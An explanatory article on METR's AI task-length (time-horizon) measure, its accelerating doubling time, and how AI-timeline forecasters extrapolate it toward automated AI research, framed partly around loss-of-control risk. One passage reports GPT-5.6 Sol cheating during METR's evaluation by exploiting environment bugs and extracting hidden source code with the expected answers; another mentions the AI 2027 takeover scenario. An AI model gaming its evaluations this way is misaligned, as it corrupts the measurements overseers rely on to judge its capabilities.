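# The growth in AI task length as evidence for both AI timelines and loss-of-control risk

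## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it has a given chance of completing, conventionally 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a November 2026 update, METR estimated that the doubling time was under four months and that the longest horizons were roughly one human working week.

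People use this curve to judge both when AI will be able to do a given kind of work and how dangerous it will be by then. The Star's article *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that techno-optimists cite the chart as evidence that artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do most of what a skilled person can do) is close, while people worried about AI safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or the odds of an AI takeover, so both groups need more than the chart to support their conclusions.

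An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. A median date, such as 2030, is one point in that distribution. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their overseers' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Forecasters extend the rate of progress shown by the curve of task length over time, while people who assess loss-of-control risk use the curve to gauge how much a system could do without human help.

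Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* with both timelines and loss-of-control risk in mind. The paper begins with the possibility that capable systems could replicate themselves and adapt outside human control, and it notes that many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. It ends by extending the curve to tasks that take a person a month. It criticizes existing benchmarks because models soon master each one and none offers a scale for comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model. Human working time can serve as such a scale because it applies to both three-second and eight-hour tasks.

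### Timing people, then running agents

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine learning research problems that are each eight hours long. The remaining 66, which METR named software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote these because models from before 2023 could do little else, so the early part of the curve would otherwise have no data.

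The tasks vary widely in length. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold by writing code for a graphics processor. A program scores every task, so the suite includes only tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

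METR measured how long tasks take by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. On the two suites of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The researchers had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks and used their own estimates.

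An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts at each task. METR now uses six, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures. They then launch about a thousand runs on a separate set of tasks, look for runs in which the model cheated, and check that its text budget was large enough. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

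METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets a success threshold at human level. In HCAST, this is the target score that the human testers were also aiming for. In RE-Bench, it is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours. The result for each agent is a list of tasks, each with a human time and the agent's success rate.

### The formula, worked for GPT-5

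Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and they fall fairly smoothly against the logarithm of human time. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The fit gives h and b for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half for any b.

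For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's evaluation as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so at t = 25 the term b(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is 2.45, so b is about 0.56.

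Once b is known, the whole curve can be calculated. Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds 98% of the time on a one-minute task and roughly 25% of the time on an eight-hour task. It would put the task length for 99% success at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones would distort the result.

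The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on b. For GPT-5 it is 5.5, and Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time can therefore be expected to succeed four times in five only on tasks of about half an hour. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can check the result and try again, but a long chain of unchecked steps needs a much higher one.

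An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half. GPT-5 falls in between. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Part of what looks like unreliability is therefore a stable difference between tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot.

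METR's approach resembles item response theory, the statistical method behind many human exams, with one change. Examiners usually infer a question's difficulty from how candidates did on it. METR sets a task's difficulty in advance by how long the task takes humans, so it can express results in minutes and hours. This method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

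### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Newcomers to the chart often think it means that an agent can work alone for two hours, but METR does not report agents' unattended running time in these measurements. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in part because they often write code in one pass and need to look up less.

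METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that does not split into independent pieces, so many short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is closer to what METR means by a long task, when each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

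An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can take over every job with an eight-hour day, or any particular share of jobs. The tasks used to measure horizons come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that no program can score.

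Task length also depends on how well the person doing the task knows the project. METR compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained its code on a small set of real changes to that code, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. On that ratio, a two-hour horizon corresponds to between seven and 24 minutes of work by a person who knows the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and puts the gap higher, at 33 and 41 times for the 80% horizon.

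### The first trend line

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against the date the developer announced the model. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. For 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons gave 204 days, so the doubling time hardly depends on the success rate chosen. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, the first model in the series, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, the last, an increase of between eleven and twelve doublings.

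The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as a proper expert, every model's horizon would be double its true value. All the points on the logarithmic plot would move up by the same distance, so the slope, and therefore the doubling time, would not change. The same holds if the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for models, provided that they are equally easy for old and new models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, an error that grows with task length would bend the trend line, and the reanalysis could not rule one out.

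METR also compared other curves and found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, which eventually levels off, is harder to rule out because its early part looks just like an exponential. METR did not fit one because it has seen no sign of slowing from which to estimate the ceiling.

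Better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use seem to account for most of the growth in task length. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. In 12 of its runs, the GPT-4 model repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. Both models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information themselves.

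### A faster line since 2023

Even the first study contained hints that a doubling time of seven months was out of date. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. A few months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Each of the recent figures is based on a handful of models, so a single unusual release can change it considerably.

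METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the next version of its measurement, in January 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less. Models were approaching that length, so the suite needed longer tasks. The new version used the same method with a larger set of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, quotes the resulting doubling times, which are 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023.

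These two lines pass through many of the same points and differ mainly in where they start, but they imply very different growth. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while one of 131 days multiplies it by almost seven. The economic model uses the faster rate because it covers the years in which people have applied frontier systems to research. That is reasonable for the model's purpose, though it leaves out four years of data. Journalists who write that METR's "original" chart showed a doubling every four months are describing the post-2023 line. The chart of March 2025 showed a doubling every seven months.

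### Where the first suite gave out

The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the central estimate literally. The post-2023 trend predicted between seven and eight hours, which is within that interval, so the jump is only weak evidence of a further acceleration.

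The interval is so wide because the model solves nearly every task in the suite. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly solves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and identifies the selection of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. Small technical decisions had also begun to affect the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that limits extreme values, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% while those of early models changed less.

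On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. METR also excludes models above 16 hours when it fits the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, uses the same rule for its own projections. The published trend line for version 1.1 therefore covers only models up to about two working days.

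In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same standard scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

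### The November 2026 update

METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which they also describe in the full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite now includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. It also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models did worse.

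Growth has continued on the tasks with checkable answers. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, because timing several experts on a task of a week or more is often too expensive.

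The successive doubling times, with the yearly growth that each implies, are these:

| Measurement | Models covered | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
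| Version 1.1, January 2026 (same source) | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Update of November 2026 (Faisal) | recent leading models | 3.6 months, about 110 days | 10 times |

The doubling time in the last column is much shorter for the post-2023 line than for the 2019 line, and the two confidence intervals for version 1.1 just fail to overlap. The further drop from 131 days to about 110 is weaker evidence of acceleration, because it lies inside the interval that METR had already given for models since 2023 and comes with a new set of tasks whose lengths are less certain. A constant rate since 2023, somewhat faster than January's central estimate, would fit both measurements. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour week takes 5.3 doublings, which is three years at the first paper's rate and about 19 months at the latest one.

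The horizons of individual models need more care, because METR measured them with different versions of the suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval or other detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | from the first paper (Kwa and colleagues) |
| o3 | 110 minutes | from the first paper; 92 minutes in a later METR figure (tdo) |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | longest measured as of January 2026 (Cotra) |
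| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours (METR) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours (METR) |
| GPT-6 Astra | about one working week | November 2026 suite (Faisal) |

The two estimates of o3's time horizon, 110 and 92 minutes, differ even though the model did not change, but a difference of that size hardly matters over a long trend. Going from o3's 110 minutes in the spring of 2025 to a 40-hour work week in the autumn of 2026 takes about four and a half doublings in roughly a year and a half, or one every four months. Starting from 92 minutes instead shortens the doubling time by only a few days.

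In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The November figure is about 40 hours, but she was forecasting results on the old suite, which could not have measured a horizon as long as a working week.

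## How timeline forecasts turn the trend into a date

To turn METR's curve into a date, a forecaster picks an ability that matters, decides what time horizon a model would need to have it, and works out when the curve gets there. The result depends on five premises:

- the time horizon of the best models today
- the doubling time
- whether the doubling time will stay constant, shrink or grow
- the time horizon that corresponds to the milestone, such as automating all the coding at an AI company
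- how long it takes to get from that milestone to wider automation

If the doubling time stays constant, one formula gives the wait for the milestone:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Most of the forecasts below use the 80% horizon, because replacing a programmer takes more than an even chance of success. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best models' 80% horizon at three hours in April 2026. If the milestone needs a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, the ratio of the required horizon to the current one is 667, which is 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the milestone arrives after 38 months, in mid-2029, and at seven months, in the autumn of 2031.

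Errors in the present horizon change the forecast date only slightly, because the formula uses the logarithm of the horizon. A systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months in the example. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. That would bring the date forward by about two months at most. An error in the doubling time changes the date more because it applies to every remaining doubling. Using seven months instead of four delays the date by more than two years.

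### The required horizon and the update of April 2026

No one can measure the horizon that a milestone requires, so forecasters have to judge it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had assumed that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

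Dividing the required time horizon by three removes log₂(3), or about 1.58, doublings. That brings the forecast date forward by about six months if the doubling time is four months, and by about 11 months if it is seven. The change is the same whether models' present horizon is one hour or 100 hours.

Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He and his colleagues cite the faster trend in METR's version 1.1, new models that had kept to the fast trend since 2024, and their own further analysis of the data. In the example with a three-hour horizon, this revision shortens the time to reach a three-year requirement by 16 months, which is more than the change in the requirement does. Together, the two revisions shorten it by 23 months. Kokotajlo's published median moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's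 median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 after Lifland shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months.

Kokotajlo used Opus 4.6 both as a new point on the curve, which supported the faster doubling time, and as his reason for lowering the requirement. Both uses are legitimate if the model was more useful in practice than its measured horizon would suggest, but if he was impressed only by the long horizon, he counted the same observation twice.

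### How AI 2027 extended the curve

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one ending, takes over the world. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the date. It forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The milestone is reached when an AI company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

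The simpler method, horizon extension, starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's measurement for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months suggested by the few models since 2024 in METR's data.

They disagreed widely about the required horizon. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose ten years. Lifland thought the requirement would be six months if the tasks were real work and the times came from the best people. He then multiplied it by 20 to allow for the difference between that standard and METR's tasks and contractors. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. That range is almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at his doubling time.

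Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a growing one. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the shrinking case, which forecasters call superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. Applying both formulas to their median inputs, from March 2025, gives these dates:

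| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months: late 2028 | 29 months: August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months: spring 2031 | 37 months: spring 2028 |
| infinite | no limit | never | 45 months: end of 2028 |

The time horizon Lifland requires for the milestone is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months if it shrinks. The required horizon therefore matters much less to someone who is confident of superexponential growth than to someone who expects a constant doubling time.

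The full model gave earlier dates than the table because it also assumed that AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived. This speed-up more than offset the few months that the model added for making the AI cheap and fast enough. With Lifland's median inputs, the model reached the milestone in September 2028 in the "exponential" case and in January 2027 in the superexponential case, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The "exponential" case was exponential only before the speed-up.

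Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, and adds time for each way real work is harder. One difficulty is working from a vague description without tests to check the result, for which Jurkovic added three months, Lifland six, and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch 18. Jurkovic's overall median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033.

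### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models, objecting most strongly to the superexponential curve. In that curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The date when the horizon becomes infinite therefore doesn't depend on today's horizon, and is the same whether a model starts at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes.

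In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. How hard a doubling is depends on how capable models already are, so a model at 15 nanoseconds would be much further back on the same curve and its doublings would be slower. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but the forecast still depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shrink. If each is 8% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months, and if each is 5% shorter, after 90 months.

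METR's data are not enough to determine that rate. titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to the 2025 measurements, and both matched the points almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for its own curve. It relied instead on two conceptual arguments, and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%.

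One argument for faster-than-exponential growth rests on the definition of the time horizon. Because task length is human working time, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with finite computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues made the same point in the original METR paper. The AI wouldn't need to be able to do everything, because tasks that no person can do have no human working time, so the measure excludes them.

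The other argument is that later doublings should need less progress because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes mostly specialized knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece by piece, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand takes mostly planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes.

Both arguments are stronger about where the curve ends than about when it starts to bend. Lifland accepts that the trend could stay exponential for many more doublings and bend only near the end. He also tested his intuition by estimating how hard different jumps in task length are, then working out what his estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before. Comparing one to four weeks with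 one to four years implied about 30% less. If he is right, most of the bending comes at horizons of weeks or more, and METR's measurements up to late 2026 would show little of it.

ryan_greenblatt, the forum name of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, expected the curve to bend even later. In August 2025 he thought it 10% to 15% likely that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as his forecast before models reached one-month tasks at 80% reliability. He put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

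titotal also found an error in the code. The model multiplied the speed of research by a factor that rose from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, the factor should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. Correcting this moved Lifland's median about nine months later. Together with other corrections, many of which a reader named Peter Johnson had prompted, it moved the median of the horizon-extension model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The largest of the other corrections, worth 13 months, was to allow for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out.

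titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model. The AI Futures Project replied that people who ignore AI timelines when deciding whether to go to law school, for example, are also betting on a date, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable as a defence of modelling. It gives no reason to trust the particular month that a model produces, and a shift of more than two years within months of publication is a reason not to.

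### From calendar time to computing power

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model. The main change is that the horizon now grows with effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the amount of computing that developers would need to train an equally capable model using the methods of a fixed date. It rises when companies use more chips or find better algorithms.

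The model uses METR's curve to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It calculates this from the forecaster's values for the present horizon, the effective compute needed for the next doubling, how much easier each later doubling gets, and the required horizon. A simulation then estimates when the leading company will reach that level of compute, given the growth in its chips and research staff and the help it gets from its own AI. If investment slows around 2030, the horizon in the model grows more slowly too, an effect that is missed by extrapolating the horizon by date alone.

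With Lifland's inputs, this model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the AI 2027 model. About one year of the delay came from new estimates, mostly of how the horizon grows. The rest came from changes unrelated to METR's measurements: two years from a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone, one from slower growth in computing and staff, and one from counting the computing that experiments need.

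The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model predicted the Automated Coder in 2029 if each doubling took less effort than the last, and in 2034 if every doubling took the same effort. But with a doubling time of four months, close to the recent trend, it predicted 2030 even if every doubling took the same effort. At the time he leaned towards thinking the recent speed-up would fade, because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) since 2024 and could not keep expanding it at that pace. By April 2026 the new models had stayed on the faster trend, and he shortened the doubling time he used.

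Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, reports a still larger effect in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing only the setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine that setting. His own model leaves out the time horizon and has eight parameters instead of 33. It assumes that AI gradually automates a larger share of research tasks as effective compute grows, and that the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, though Kwa describes most of its inputs as educated guesses.

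By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had reached a similar view of its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named two "huge weaknesses". The first is that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the curve is, and this disagreement leads to vastly different dates. They kept the horizon as one of three methods and gave the most weight to the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

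The horizon might also need to grow less than any of these models assumed. Cotra suggests that most software projects lasting many months may be bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. A team can often finish a month-long project sooner by splitting it up, although several people can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that consistently handle 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, perhaps with some AIs dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Eighty hours is 4.6 doublings below a work year, so requiring only an 80-hour horizon would bring the milestone forward by about a year and a half at a four-month doubling time.

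Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can complete without knowing anything about the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient, and they can keep far more records than a human team would. The argument is also a practical reason to think a finite horizon could be enough, even though an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

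### From coding to the rest of research

Once an Automated Coder exists, people would still have to decide which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project uses "research taste" to mean skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its model reaches the next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, when AI matches the best human researcher in taste as well. The time this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much faster research goes when coding barely slows it down but experiments still need scarce chips. The model uses METR's curve only to forecast the Automated Coder, so the dates for later milestones depend on other estimates, most of which are based on less data.

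Greenblatt split the same step differently. In August 2025 he expected about two years between AI doing one-month tasks at 80% reliability and AI doing all research engineering, then another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research and development. These gaps affect the forecast date as much as the doubling time does. By his estimates, a forecaster who assumes that research is automated once AI can do one-month tasks would pick a date two to four years too early.

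Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the gap in judgment is real. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to see whether the choice was a good one. METR's time horizon can therefore keep doubling while research taste improves more slowly.

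Much of the disagreement among forecasters comes from their different views of how well the horizon reflects real ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree by decades about human-level AI. It gives the example of Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Another year of rapid growth in the horizon wouldn't settle that dispute, since both could have expected it.

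### How the forecasts have fared

None of the predicted milestones is far enough past its forecast date to test whether it needs the horizon forecasters assumed. We can already check how well forecasters predicted the horizon itself and other measures of progress, and most of them have underestimated the horizon.

The formula reproduces Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast, in which he expected a doubling time of 170 days. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, so a two-week horizon (80 hours) was 5.1 doublings away, which gives the start of 2028, as he said. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so a one-month horizon (167 hours) at that reliability was 8.6 doublings, or four years, away. He had thought 2025 might bring a larger jump. When it did not, he cut his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

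His doubling time has proved too long. It implies a 40-hour horizon in July 2027, but METR reported roughly that length about eight months earlier, in November 2026, though with a new set of tasks. He calculated that models would need to double their horizon every 96 days to reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which he thought was about 25% likely. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, they would get there in the spring of 2028 if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. That undercuts much of his reason for lowering the 2029 probability, although his estimate of about two years between one-month tasks and automated engineering would still put full automation after 2029.

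In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt has since estimated that the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, up from the factor of about four he had expected. He also now expects faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, having previously expected slightly slower progress. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so the choice of tasks can shift the starting point of a forecast by more than a year. The forecast then also depends on how much of an AI company's coding has results that are easy to check.

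In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. In early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

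If METR's November estimate of about 40 hours is comparable with the earlier figures, Cotra's January median was too low by 0.7 doublings and her March guess was too high by at least 1.3, so her revision was further off than her original forecast. The comparison is rough, and the year was not over in November. Still, an estimate for a single model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, was weak evidence for such a large revision.

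Other forecasters also underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP, where most participants expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours for the end of the year, which seemed on track when he reviewed the record in October. He traces many of his own misses on AI progress to early 2025, when no one could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the new rate.

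The AI Futures Project has checked its scenario, *AI 2027*, against events in more detail. It estimates how fast reality has moved relative to each number in the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. Revenue at the leading company was slightly ahead of schedule. AI's speed-up of research was behind, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it had been at the start.

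The score for the time horizon depends on which version of the prediction is used. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical April 2025 model run that matches the *AI 2027* scenario. But a graph published alongside *AI 2027* mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. Readers who compared new models with the published graph were testing a curve that the forecasting model had not produced.

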